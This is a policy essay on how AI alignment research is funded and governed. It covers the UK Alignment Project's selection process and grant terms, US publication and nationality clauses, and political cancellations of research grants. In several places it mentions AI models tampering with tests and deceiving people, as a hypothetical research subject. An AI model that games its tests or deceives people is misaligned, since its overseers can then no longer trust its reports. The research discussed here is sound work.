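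The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for judging proposals. A proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and the team had to be capable of carrying it out. To be innovative, a project had to go beyond small improvements to existing work, which probably counted against plans to replicate earlier experiments. To be actionable, it needed clear outputs and a plausible route to practical use. Applicants were also supposed to consider the needs of industry or regulators. A proof that some safety method can never work might be valuable without giving companies a tool to use.

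Each shortlisted team then spent about three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, who could suggest a different scope or method and make a final check before the team applied. This helped economists and mathematicians who had never worked on AI safety. It also let the institute redirect research without rejecting anything, because few applicants would ignore advice from the organisation running the competition. Comparing the short and final proposals would show how often this happened, but the institute has not published them side by side.

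Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, because the institute wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", in which sponsors favour proposals they have helped to write. This was a sensible precaution, but sponsors had already eliminated about seven in eight applications by that stage.

### Did the companies have a vote?

A separate selection board made the final decisions after the panel gave its recommendations, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The rules do not name the board's members, reserve seats for companies or mention a veto. But each funder could review and score full applications by its own criteria, so Anthropic and AWS, which had joined at the start, could have influenced the results. Since funders could use their own agreements, a company could presumably also have refused to pay for a particular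 project, leaving another funder free to pay for it.

OpenAI had less opportunity to influence the first round. It says its money did not affect the selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects the programme could support. The dates support this, because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. In a second round, it would have been an established partner with the same right as the other partners to score applications.

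A seven-member advisory board guided the project's direction and research focus. Its members included Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The agenda recommended lists of ideas from Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to applicants looking for a topic.

Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The rules required assessors to consider conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision. The field has few senior researchers, so a funder that wants expert advice will often have to take it from people whose colleagues are applying. Publishing the board members' names and recording who stepped aside for each decision would let outsiders judge how well the institute handled these conflicts.

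### What the winners studied

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to pursue as few aims of its own as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception. This was recognisably alignment research before the grant, so the funding probably let LawZero do more of it without changing the research question.

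The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Among other subjects, they are studying memory. A developer can build an AI system that forgets a conversation, which an employer cannot make an employee do, and this may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour. In this case the programme seems to have drawn established researchers to a new problem, as intended, although they might have chosen it anyway.

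Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, had already developed one designed to follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. The grant will pay for tests on larger models and for research on whether the optimiser can steer training towards aligned behaviour.

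The steering experiments seem to address a new question, but the team will also study whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance, which would interest any AI company. Unlike NSF's 2023 safety programme, the Alignment Project had no rule against projects that mainly improve performance, so a researcher could more easily bring in existing capabilities work by emphasising its possible use for safety.

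### What researchers agreed to

DSIT's standard agreement gave the department more control than NSF has under an ordinary grant. The department could change a project's scope by giving reasonable written notice, but researchers could "not make any changes" without a signed variation. If a scientist traced test tampering to an early stage of training and wanted to run new experiments, they would usually only have to notify NSF of the new method. Under DSIT's agreement, they would probably need permission, unless the project's description was broad enough to cover the experiments.

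The department reviewed each project every month against agreed performance measures. After a review it could redefine those measures, or reduce or end the grant. It paid monthly in arrears, so the university had to spend its own money first. Either side could end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice, which the department had shortened from three months. This power is called termination for convenience, and the White House's budget office proposed in 2026 to extend it to American grants. It was already a standard term for alignment researchers in Britain, and the institute told applicants that the agreement was typically not negotiable.

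These terms best suit short projects with definite products. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general. The government's financial year may explain the difference, because recipients could not keep unspent money after 31 March without permission. A university could use such a grant to fund part of a doctoral student's work, but not a whole doctorate.

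The agreement also limited the protection researchers could get from having several funders. They had to tell the department before accepting outside money towards the project's costs, and the department could refuse permission at its "sole discretion". It could suspend or end a grant if the recipient took money from an organisation whose activities were likely to damage the department's reputation.

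Another clause let the department act if a university employee brought the department "into disrepute". The clause was probably meant to cover misconduct, and the agreement explicitly allows researchers to spend the grant on publishing results and giving independent advice to government. There is no sign that the department has used any of these powers against an Alignment Project grant. But a cautious university might still worry about a paper that embarrassed the department, because the department could end the grant in six weeks without having to mention the paper.

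AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits on top of the original fund, which allowed academics to run experiments they could not otherwise afford. Because credits are far more useful to teams that train models than to teams that prove theorems, they could make experimental work more attractive, although the institute said it had no preference between theory and experiment.

### The missing second round

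In February 2026, the AI Security Institute and the government both said a second round would open that summer. The institute later said on its Alignment Project website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to offer other academic grants. No direct replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

A lack of money for AI security does not explain the gap. In October the government set out about £600 million of funding, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The largest part was for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic offered that initiative up to £200 million in credits for their models, about seven times the value of the whole Alignment Project.

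The package also included an extra £120 million for UK AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute could use some of this for academic alignment grants, but the announcement included no commitment to do so. It still had its own alignment team and was advertising a post on it in October. Government alignment research was therefore continuing, but more of it may now take place inside a government department, where ministers have more control over the agenda and researchers have less job security than tenured professors.

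British academics could also apply to ARIA, which had two related programmes open for funding in September, according to its *Funded projects*. One of them, Safeguarded AI, supports mathematical methods for proving that AI systems will behave safely. It was running before the Alignment Project closed to applications and covers a narrower range of methods, so it is an alternative for some researchers rather than a replacement.

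Britain also has a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute's directors wrote to him on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). There is little evidence that the change of leader affected alignment funding. Kanishka Narayan was AI minister both when the government promised the second round and when it announced the October package, and the institute is still part of the same department. The move towards security began in February 2025, well before Burnham took office.

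### Safety in numbers

Having several funders can protect researchers, as it once protected Michael Stonebraker's database project. If one partner in the Alignment Project disliked a proposal, another could still pay for it. For example, a charity might welcome a project that a government is reluctant to fund because it has no clear use for policy. The variety of the 60 projects suggests that the partners did not insist on a single approach.

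Stonebraker could put his case to each agency separately, but applicants to the Alignment Project all had to pass the same first review by the institute's own experts. If they rejected an idea, the other funders would not score it, even if one of them might have liked it. Pooling saved applicants from writing a dozen proposals, but it also gave the institute's judgement more influence than it would have had in separate competitions.

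The missing second round also showed the weakness of relying on one organiser. The project's website lists 16 backers, including the institute, and all of them depended on the institute to run the competition. Any of them can still fund alignment research alone, as CIFAR did before it joined, but researchers waiting for the second round lost the chance to apply to all of them at once.

The partners also share some interests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all sell AI, and the British government wants more people to use it. Announcing the new money in February, Narayan said that trust was one of the biggest barriers to adoption and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". All of these funders have good reason to want methods that make powerful AI systems safe enough to release, but less reason to pay for research on whether companies should build such systems at all, or on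 how a government could stop them.

The programme's rules did not forbid those subjects, and they allowed policy research that fitted the priorities. But the two main questions were about how to make powerful systems safe, on the assumption that such systems would exist. That assumption matters less for a technical project, such as the test-tampering study, because a company and a government would both want the answer. It matters more if the study finds that every available remedy fails. The institute works with AI companies and tests their models before release, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the firms that such a finding would embarrass. A charity that took no money from those firms could fund the follow-up without that difficulty, but only if the researchers could approach it outside the common competition.

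## Clauses on publication, secrecy and nationality

Clauses in a government research award can limit who works on a project and when the results appear. In the United States, the main protection against such limits is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A university study of why AI models tamper with tests would normally qualify, but a company's confidential work on its next model would not, because the definition excludes proprietary research and product development.

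### Directive 189

The directive followed years of argument over whether open science was helping the Soviet Union. According to AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an opinion piece from November 1985, officials had been debating limits on scientific communication since a Defense Science Board report in 1976. In 1982 the Pentagon and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open publication.

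The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) makes openness the rule for federally funded fundamental research "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over the research, the funding agency has to classify it. The agency must consider whether classification is needed before making an award, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. It is not supposed to leave research unclassified and then require scientists to ask permission to publish. A university can therefore find out whether a project is secret before signing, and turn it down if it is.

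The directive has one exception, for restrictions that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the new policy, called this phrase a loophole that could let the administration reassert control. The most important statutes for universities are the export control laws, which cover technical information as well as equipment.

### How one clause can remove the protection

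Under American export rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export, which may need a licence. Fundamental research is exempt. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, treats the exemption as protecting both publication and foreign researchers' participation in a project.

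The export-control exemption for fundamental research depends on the research being open. If a university lets a sponsor veto publication on security grounds, the project may no longer qualify. A limit on foreign staff can have a similar effect. Under the export rules for military technology, government-funded university research loses the exemption if specific controls restrict who may access the results.

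If a defence sponsor adds a clause to the test-tampering grant requiring its approval before publication, the university's export office has to check whether the project involves controlled technology. If it does, a Chinese doctoral student may need a licence to see the work, and the university may find it easier to move the student to another project, even though the sponsor never asked for that. Most studies of commercial chatbots probably involve no controlled technology, so the clause would usually lead to paperwork and delay. The risk of exclusion is greater in research on military systems.

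The Pentagon has had to return to this policy several times. In February 2002 it drafted a rule that would have required researchers to get its approval before discussing or publishing findings from any unclassified research it sponsored. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2003), the Pentagon withdrew the draft after academics objected. The firm also noted that accepting such limits may violate a university's own policies.

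Restrictions in individual awards also became more common after the attacks of September 2001. FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reports that in June 2008 a senior Pentagon official, John Young, told the armed services and defence agencies to stop adding security restrictions to unclassified fundamental research. His successor, Ashton Carter, later issued nearly identical guidance, and FAS could find no clear reason for the repetition. One possible reason is that contracting officials were still adding the clauses.

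### Stanford and the artificial heart

Stanford University challenged a publication clause in court in 1990, relying on the Constitution rather than Directive 189. The dispute concerned medical research unrelated to national security. In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had announced a five-year study of an artificial heart device, for which two academic institutions would each receive about $1.5 million.

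The contract's confidentiality clause required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer had another 60 days to decide. After that, the researchers could only sue. The clause covered unvalidated findings that might lead people to false and dangerous conclusions, as well as findings that might have "adverse effects" on the agency.

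Philip Oyer, a Stanford heart surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost twenty years, objected to the clause when he submitted the university's proposal. Stanford signed the contract in 1990 on condition that the two sides resolve the issue. They could not, and at the end of August the institute withdrew the contract. A week later it gave the work to St. Louis University, which apparently had no objection. The clause had determined which university would do the research, although no official had blocked a paper.

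In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), the federal judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford. The government admitted that it could not impose such a restraint on scientists it did not fund, so Greene had to decide whether funding the research made a difference. Earlier that year, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had let the government stop federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. Greene gave two reasons for treating Stanford differently.

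The clinics' staff could still discuss abortion outside the funded project, but Oyer needed permission to discuss his findings at any time, even if somebody else paid for the occasion. The Supreme Court had also said that vague or overly broad funding conditions could not restrict speech at universities. Greene found this clause hopelessly vague because it did not specify who would decide whether a finding was validated or what counted as harm to the agency. The contracting officer did not have to be a scientist. A careful university would therefore publish only what the officer had approved.

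The government also argued that early results might give patients false hope. Greene replied that officials had no authority to "regulate citizens' hopes". About 13 months after Stanford had lost the contract, he ordered the government to award it to Stanford without the clause.

The ruling has limited value as a precedent because it came from a single trial court, and other judges do not have to follow it. An agency could also write a narrower clause, with precise standards applied by a scientist, that a court might uphold. Stanford did not contest the contract's protections for patients' personal details and proprietary information, and the case did not concern classified research. The challenge also depended on a university having the money and confidence to sue.

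A similar clause could seriously harm AI safety research. The two waiting periods total 105 days, more than a quarter of a 12-month AI Forge project. If the imaginary scientist found that a safety technique the agency had promoted made test tampering worse, the finding could easily count as having an adverse effect on the agency.

### AI Forge's nationality rules

DARPA (2026) describes AI Forge's projects as "fundamental AI research", which fits the programme's open licence. According to GovSignals, all work proposed to the programme must meet its requirements for fundamental research. The programme's published answers to applicants do not mention government approval of papers, although each winning university will negotiate its own subcontract.

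The rules on who may take part are much less open. A project has one principal investigator, who leads it, and may have several co-investigators. All of them must be US citizens or permanent residents. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a separate acknowledgement and justification, fill in a government form and upload two identity documents. The government must approve them before they take part in the pitch stage. A team without foreign members submits a single form saying so.

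Some of this looks like ordinary visitor screening, since the form includes questions about the meeting where teams present their projects, but limiting who can lead a project goes further. Under Directive 189, agencies may not restrict the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it. A critic could call the nationality rule a restriction on conduct. DARPA could reply that the rule only limits who can lead an award, and that foreign researchers can still do almost all of the work.

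GovSignals tells applicants that someone on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers, may serve as a faculty researcher or technical lead. A professor from India could design the test-tampering experiments and supervise them daily, while an American colleague who gives the project 20 per cent of their time is listed as its leader. In that case, the nationality rule would affect who is named on the application more than it would affect the research.

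Working on a project without being a named investigator would put a professor at a disadvantage. Only a principal investigator or co-investigator may present the project on Pitch Day, so the person who knows the work best might have to let someone else present it. Universities also consider the grants a researcher has led when they decide on promotion. A young professor who expects to wait years for permanent residence may therefore choose a subject that another funder supports.

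The limit of one proposal per university increases the effect of the nationality rules. An administrator deciding which group to endorse has a reason to prefer one with an American leader and few foreign members, because a late approval could keep someone out of the pitch stage. American computer science departments recruit heavily from abroad, so this preference could exclude many strong groups.

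The rules may also influence which universities apply. Those with policies against restricted research have to decide whether the nationality rules violate them. Winners will also need basic security for non-public government information, which is easier for a university that already has defence contracts. GovSignals lowers this barrier by letting universities apply while still setting up their systems. Princeton and Caltech, like Stanford, were missing from the forum's August membership list, but nothing shows that they stayed away because of these rules.

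The nationality rules cannot keep results from other countries if teams publish them under an open licence. They make more sense as a way to control access to material the teams will not publish, such as government data or the internal workings of companies' models. DARPA already uses a risk-based security review for senior and key staff on its grants and cooperative agreements. Such a review can consider each person's connections, whereas the nationality rule bars both a British professor and an employee of a Chinese military laboratory from leading a project.

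### Limits on foreign collaboration

The grant rule that the White House's budget office proposed in May 2026 would restrict research partners as well as staff. It would bar universities from using federal money to collaborate with "covered" foreign countries or entities (OMB, 2026). The ban would include travel and a share of overheads, but universities could still pay for such work with other money. An agency head could allow an exception for a project that posed no security risk and served the national interest.

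The countries would include China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and North Korea, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). The list might grow, because the rule would also cover countries under sanctions or other security restrictions. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, thinks the rule could even reach European allies that have faced American limits on computer chip exports (quoted in Zhang, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, 2026).

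NSF announced its own restrictions in July, in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. These apply to organisations on government lists rather than to whole countries, but the lists include many Chinese universities and research institutes, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*. Both plans go further than the Wolf Amendment, an existing law that limits NASA's dealings with China.

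| | Wolf Amendment | OMB proposal | NSF plan of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | NASA and White House science offices | Federal grants in general | NSF awards |
| Partners affected | China and Chinese-owned companies | Several countries and entities linked to them | Organisations on US restricted lists |
| Scope | Two-sided collaborations | Collaborations of any size | NSF-funded projects, plus leading researchers' outside posts and research support |

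The number of partners matters in AI safety because large groups often build evaluations together. Suppose researchers at a dozen universities are writing shared tests for deceptive behaviour, and one researcher works at a covered Chinese institution. The Wolf Amendment would not prevent an American member from using NASA money, because the project involves more than two sides. Under the OMB proposal, the American would need an exception, another source of money or a project without the Chinese member. Donovan expects universities to avoid foreign partners and ask for exceptions only when they have to.

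NSF's plan, unlike OMB's, applies beyond the funded project. While the NSF award lasted, a leading researcher could not hold a post at a restricted institution or accept its research money, even for unrelated work. Greene objected to a clause that applied to Stanford's scientists outside their project, though he was concerned with speech rather than jobs and money.

Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argues that the OMB restrictions would also disqualify federally funded research from the export exemption. This is less certain than the effect of a publication veto, because a ban on spending grant money with certain partners does not stop anyone from publishing. But the argument could lead a cautious university to consult its lawyers before letting a foreign student join a project.

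Restrictions on spending can also delay publication. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the OMB proposal would let researchers charge publication costs to a grant only if a statute required publication or the agency had approved the cost beforehand. The agency would also have to expressly approve conference attendance. The conference restriction matters more to AI researchers, who publish much of their work at conferences. They could still post a paper online for free, but might struggle to pay for the trip to present it. University associations told OMB that the cost limits would conflict with federal rules requiring public access to results (EDUCAUSE Review, *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements*, 2026).

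Congress's temporary block on the OMB rule does not specifically mention NSF's guidance, which keeps a milder version of the agency's collaboration limits. Research organisations still say these limits would complicate compliance and discourage useful partnerships (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

### When safety findings are dangerous

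Some AI safety research produces information that an attacker could use. Researchers testing a model's safeguards may find a reliable way around them, and those measuring dangerous capabilities may learn which models would be most useful to a criminal. If they publish everything immediately, attackers may act before developers can fix the weakness. Computer security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed period.

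Keeping a result secret has its own dangers, because other researchers cannot check it. If a team reports privately that a new training method stops a model from tampering with tests, its sponsor may rely on the method even though the model has only learned to tamper in ways the team did not measure. An outside group could repeat the experiment with different checks and find the mistake. Secrecy also keeps a sound method from developers who could use it, and attackers may still discover the weakness it fixes.

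Researchers can often satisfy both concerns by publishing the general finding and its evidence while withholding the instructions that would make an attack easy. This works less well when the instructions are the evidence, as with a claim that an attack defeats every known defence. A trusted outside group could then check the result privately. A clause allowing a short delay for a specific danger would support these practices. The heart institute's clause did not, because it gave an official control over anything that might embarrass the agency.

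These arguments do little to justify limiting collaboration by nationality. A foreign researcher may be best placed to find an error in an American safety claim, and a citizen can publish a dangerous method as easily as a foreigner can.

### Have clauses stopped papers?

There is little public evidence that award clauses have delayed or prevented the publication of AI safety research. There seems to be no publicly known case of an American agency using one to block an AI safety paper. AI Forge had published no results by late August. Stanford's lawsuit is good evidence that a clause can cause research to move from one university to another, but Stanford refused the clause before it could affect a paper.

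More recent evidence comes from other fields. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes reports that NIH was telling grant holders to ask permission before writing any paper with someone at a foreign institution. NASA had reportedly warned some researchers that papers with co-authors in China might break its rules. The effect could be large if other agencies required such permission, because 40 per cent of articles by American researchers in 2022 involved international partners.

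These clauses could be doing harm in AI safety even though no cases are known. A researcher who expects an objection may leave out a result or never write the paper, and a university that refuses a clause usually loses the award quietly instead of suing. Agencies could provide better evidence by reporting how many papers they review before publication, how long the reviews take and how many papers they refuse.

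## Cancelled grants and political review of awards

An agency's power to cancel grants can change research even in projects whose grants it never cancels. Universities hire staff and admit doctoral students expecting a grant to run its full term. If officials cancelled one grant in twenty each year at random, a three-year project would have about an 86 per cent chance of reaching its end, and a doctorate that needs five years of funding would have a 77 per cent chance. If the risk depends instead on a grant's subject or wording, scientists can reduce it by choosing a safer subject or deleting a few words, and these changes would not appear in a count of cancelled grants.

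American agencies have cancelled thousands of grants since January 2025. *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that scientists often learned of the cancellations mid-project, from form letters that gave few details. The fullest public account of how officials chose which grants to cancel comes from a lawsuit that six University of California researchers brought in June 2025 on behalf of their colleagues.

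### How the keyword lists worked

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop supporting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). To find the affected awards, NSF took search terms from a 2024 report by Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. In it, Cruz accused NSF of politicising science and listed hundreds of terms meant to identify the grants responsible. According to Higher Ed Dive, the terms included "biases", "equitable", "hate speech", "advocates" and "historically".

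NSF ran the terms through an internal search tool, then sent form letters saying the awards did not match its current priorities. It told the court that it had used "general criteria" instead of assessing each grant. It did not consider what each researcher would lose, and it did not give the money to other projects.

Other agencies used different methods, which they admitted in court papers in July 2026. The table shows what they disclosed about University of California grants and, for the Energy Department, grants nationwide.

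| Agency | How officials chose grants | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Terms from the Cruz report | Did not link terms to particular grants |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Search tool, with terms such as "health equity" and "structural racism" | More than 1,000 grants cancelled or suspended |
| Department of Transportation | Aims such as "transportation equity" | Six grants cancelled, for projects worth about $42 million |
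| Department of Energy | How the recipient's state voted in 2024 | 283 grants cancelled |

The researchers put their total loss at nearly $2 billion across one very large university system, according to CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gave a national estimate of $12 billion for cancelled NIH projects. NIH told the court that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in 2025, might have used AI to pick grants for cancellation.

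The Pentagon's review of 1970 was crude, but officials at least wrote a statement about every project, and senior officials could overrule reviewers who did not know the field. A keyword search allows no such correction unless somebody reads the flagged proposals. A mathematician in 1970 could save a project by adding the word "communications", while an NSF applicant today can lower the risk of being flagged by leaving out "equitable".

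A laboratory in California could not have avoided the Energy Department's cancellations by changing its proposal. In October 2025 the department ended 283 grants in states that had voted for Kamala Harris and spared 340 in states that had voted for Donald Trump. It admitted that it had decided "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", according to Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm that represents the researchers.

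### Did the cuts reach AI safety?

NSF's keyword search was likely to flag research on fairness in AI, because a study of whether hiring software treats applicants of different races equally can hardly avoid the word "biases". In April 2025 NSF also explicitly named misinformation and disinformation, alongside DEI and environmental justice, among the subjects of awards it had ended.

It is much less clear whether NSF ended any awards for alignment, interpretability or robustness. The cancelled projects that Higher Ed Dive and CalMatters describe concern health, transport and recruiting science students, and none involves AI. This is only weak evidence that NSF cancelled no alignment awards, because both outlets were covering a lawsuit about one university system, not auditing NSF's computing awards. NSF gave the court a list of the awards it had cancelled but did not say which term had flagged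 each one, so a robustness grant on that list would not prove that officials objected to robustness research.

A technical proposal could match the list by accident. The adjustable numbers inside a neural network are called weights and biases, so an interpretability researcher may repeatedly use the listed word "biases" without mentioning race or sex. "Historically" is also listed, and it could appear in a sentence such as "Historically, developers have trained models on human feedback." NSF's method did not require anyone to read the proposal, which would have been enough to dismiss these matches.

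Projects on "trustworthy AI" were more exposed because they often combine technical safety with fairness. A team might plan to test whether a medical model resists tampering and whether it works equally well for men and women. Dropping the second test would make the project safer to propose, and the team would have changed its research without NSF rejecting anything.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 alleges that NIH screens grants for 235 keywords on subjects including gender identity, climate change, vaccines and misinformation (Schwartz, 2026, *Researchers sue NIH alleging unconstitutional grant screening process*). According to the complaint, researchers whose grants NIH flags often have to remove the subject from their work, modify the project or risk losing the money. The court has not yet tested these claims. Removing a word can be harmless relabelling if the experiments stay the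 same, but modifying the project redirects the research. NIH's records should show how often that happens, because the agency would have both versions of the proposal.

Cancelling one grant can also end many projects. When the Department of Transportation ended three grants led by a professor at the University of California, Davis, 77 researchers abandoned 79 projects in progress, CalMatters reports. The project leaders had to lay off more than 40 student assistants or scramble for other money to pay them. Even if a court orders an agency to resume payments, some students may already have taken other jobs. In AI, a long interruption may also spoil an experiment that compares how a company's models behave over time, because the company may withdraw one of them before funding resumes.

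### Which court can restore a grant

In August 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder for researchers to recover cancelled grants. William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, had ruled that NIH acted arbitrarily when it ended grants connected with DEI, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy. A closely divided Court temporarily let NIH stop paying nearly $800 million in grants (WBHM, *Supreme Court allows NIH to stop making nearly $800M in research grants*), but it kept Young's block on the NIH guidance behind the cancellations (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants*, 2025).

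The order depended on which court hears which kind of claim. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States to a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court treated a demand that NIH keep paying a grant as a contract claim. An ordinary federal court could therefore review NIH's policy, but probably could not order NIH to restore grants on the ground that the agency had acted arbitrarily.

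The Court of Federal Claims can generally award money but cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant, so a university that wins there may be paid long after the research team has broken up. Individual scientists have a further problem because the university usually holds the grant. The University of California researchers argued that their claims could not be contract claims, since they had no contract with the government. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), holding that the answer depends on the kind of claim, not who brings it. A scientist whose university decides not to sue may therefore have no court in which to argue that the agency gave no proper reason for cancelling the grant.

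The researchers did much better with a constitutional argument. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that NSF and two other agencies had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by ending grants because of views they thought the researchers held. Ordinary federal courts can hear that claim, and the judges upheld an order restoring those grants. They directed the complaints about unexplained form letters towards the Court of Federal Claims.

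The government argued that it was entitled to stop funding programmes it no longer believed in, and that it had done only that. The Ninth Circuit answered that the agencies had singled out individual awards for their perceived viewpoint and had not closed any programme. The government also relied on a 1998 Supreme Court case, *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley*, which let an arts agency consider "general standards of decency" when awarding competitive grants. The Ninth Circuit replied that the artists in *Finley* had challenged the general standard, and that the justices had left open how to treat a challenge to a decision against a particular artist.

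It is uncertain how much this ruling would protect alignment research. The judges held that terms such as "equity" express a point of view rather than name a neutral topic. "Interpretability" looks like a neutral topic, so an agency could probably legally close its whole interpretability programme. If it kept the programme but cancelled the grants of researchers who had warned that advanced AI might be uncontrollable, that would be much closer to what the judges condemned. Those researchers would still have to prove that the agency cancelled their grants because of their views. The University of California researchers could prove motive partly because agencies had written their keywords down.

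The ruling also gives less help to applicants who never received a grant. The researchers' own lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (Farella Braun + Martel, 2026) that exercising discretion before an award is "materially different" from cancelling one afterwards. That argument is sensible in a case about cancellations, but it concedes a good deal to officials who turn down proposals.

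On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. It gave no reasons and no justice recorded a dissent, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The lower court's ruling therefore stands in the western states, but it is preliminary and does not bind courts elsewhere. The researchers have asked the trial judge, Rita Lin, for a final decision without a trial. The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends the cancellations, arguing that the law leaves such decisions to the agencies and that the researchers cannot sue over grants to which they are not parties.

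Other cases have partly favored researchers. NIH settled with 16 state attorneys general and agreed to review applications again without its guidance against DEI. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for California and 22 other states in a dispute over a phrase in many of the form letters, that an award "no longer effectuates" agency priorities. The judge found that the government could not use this phrase to cancel existing grants on the grounds that its priorities had changed since the award.

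### From the August 2025 order to the 2026 rule

By then the administration was trying to make political control of grants routine. An executive order that President Trump signed on 7 August 2025 required each agency to have senior appointees review new calls for proposals and discretionary awards, meaning awards whose recipients the agency chooses. Those awards had to advance the president's priorities, and peer review was to be only advisory. The order also directed the White House's budget office (OMB) to revise the general grant regulations so that agencies could end awards for convenience.

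The rule that OMB and 41 other agencies proposed on 29 May 2026 would turn much of this into binding regulation. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026), the appointees who review awards would have to use their "independent judgment" and could not treat the reviewers' recommendations as decisive or "routinely" defer to them. Appointees could presumably still agree with the reviewers most of the time. But few will know enough about neural networks to judge an interpretability proposal independently, so they would probably rely on what the applicant wrote about national priorities.

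Political control would begin before anyone applied, because each programme's goals would have to match administration policy, as the Congressional Research Service points out. After the award, an agency could end a grant that no longer fitted its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". It would have to give the university only a brief summary of its reasons, and would have to offer a hearing or an appeal only if it accused the university of breaking the terms. It could also suspend a project for up to 90 days.

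These terms would make unconstitutional cancellations harder to expose. A regulation cannot override the First Amendment, but a statement that ending a grant is in the agency's interest reveals much less than a list of forbidden words. The rule would also let agencies end a whole class of awards at once, according to *Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Proposed Federal Grant Rule*, a summary by the medical research advocacy group Research!America. Such a cancellation could more closely resemble closing a programme, which the Ninth Circuit said the government may do.

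One provision of the rule would forbid the use of awards "in support of disparate-impact studies". A policy has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group than another, and measuring such differences is a standard way to test AI systems for fairness. The ban might even cover some work on safeguards, such as testing whether a chatbot's safety filter blocks harmless questions more often when people write them in African American English. OMB might say that it meant only studies that support legal claims of discrimination, but a cautious university would not want to risk losing a grant over it.

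### The argument over accountability

The government has a reasonable case for more control. Voters elect a president partly to decide how to spend public money, and they cannot vote out a peer reviewer. Reviewers also have their own interests, and can keep approving their colleagues' work long after outsiders have stopped seeing the point of it. The August 2025 order alleged that grants had funded ideological projects and that other scientists could not reproduce some published results. The Justice Department has argued that funding decisions should not be open to "judicial second-guessing", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and that DEI policies can hide racial discrimination.

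OMB also compares the new termination power with the government's long-standing power to end contracts, but the comparison is weak for basic research. OMB's argument is that the government should be able to stop paying for a study it no longer needs, just as the Pentagon can stop buying a tank. But a tank maker charges for the risk of cancellation and can sell its skills to other buyers. A university usually cannot add a premium to a grant to cover that risk, and a half-finished experiment on test tampering may be worth nothing.

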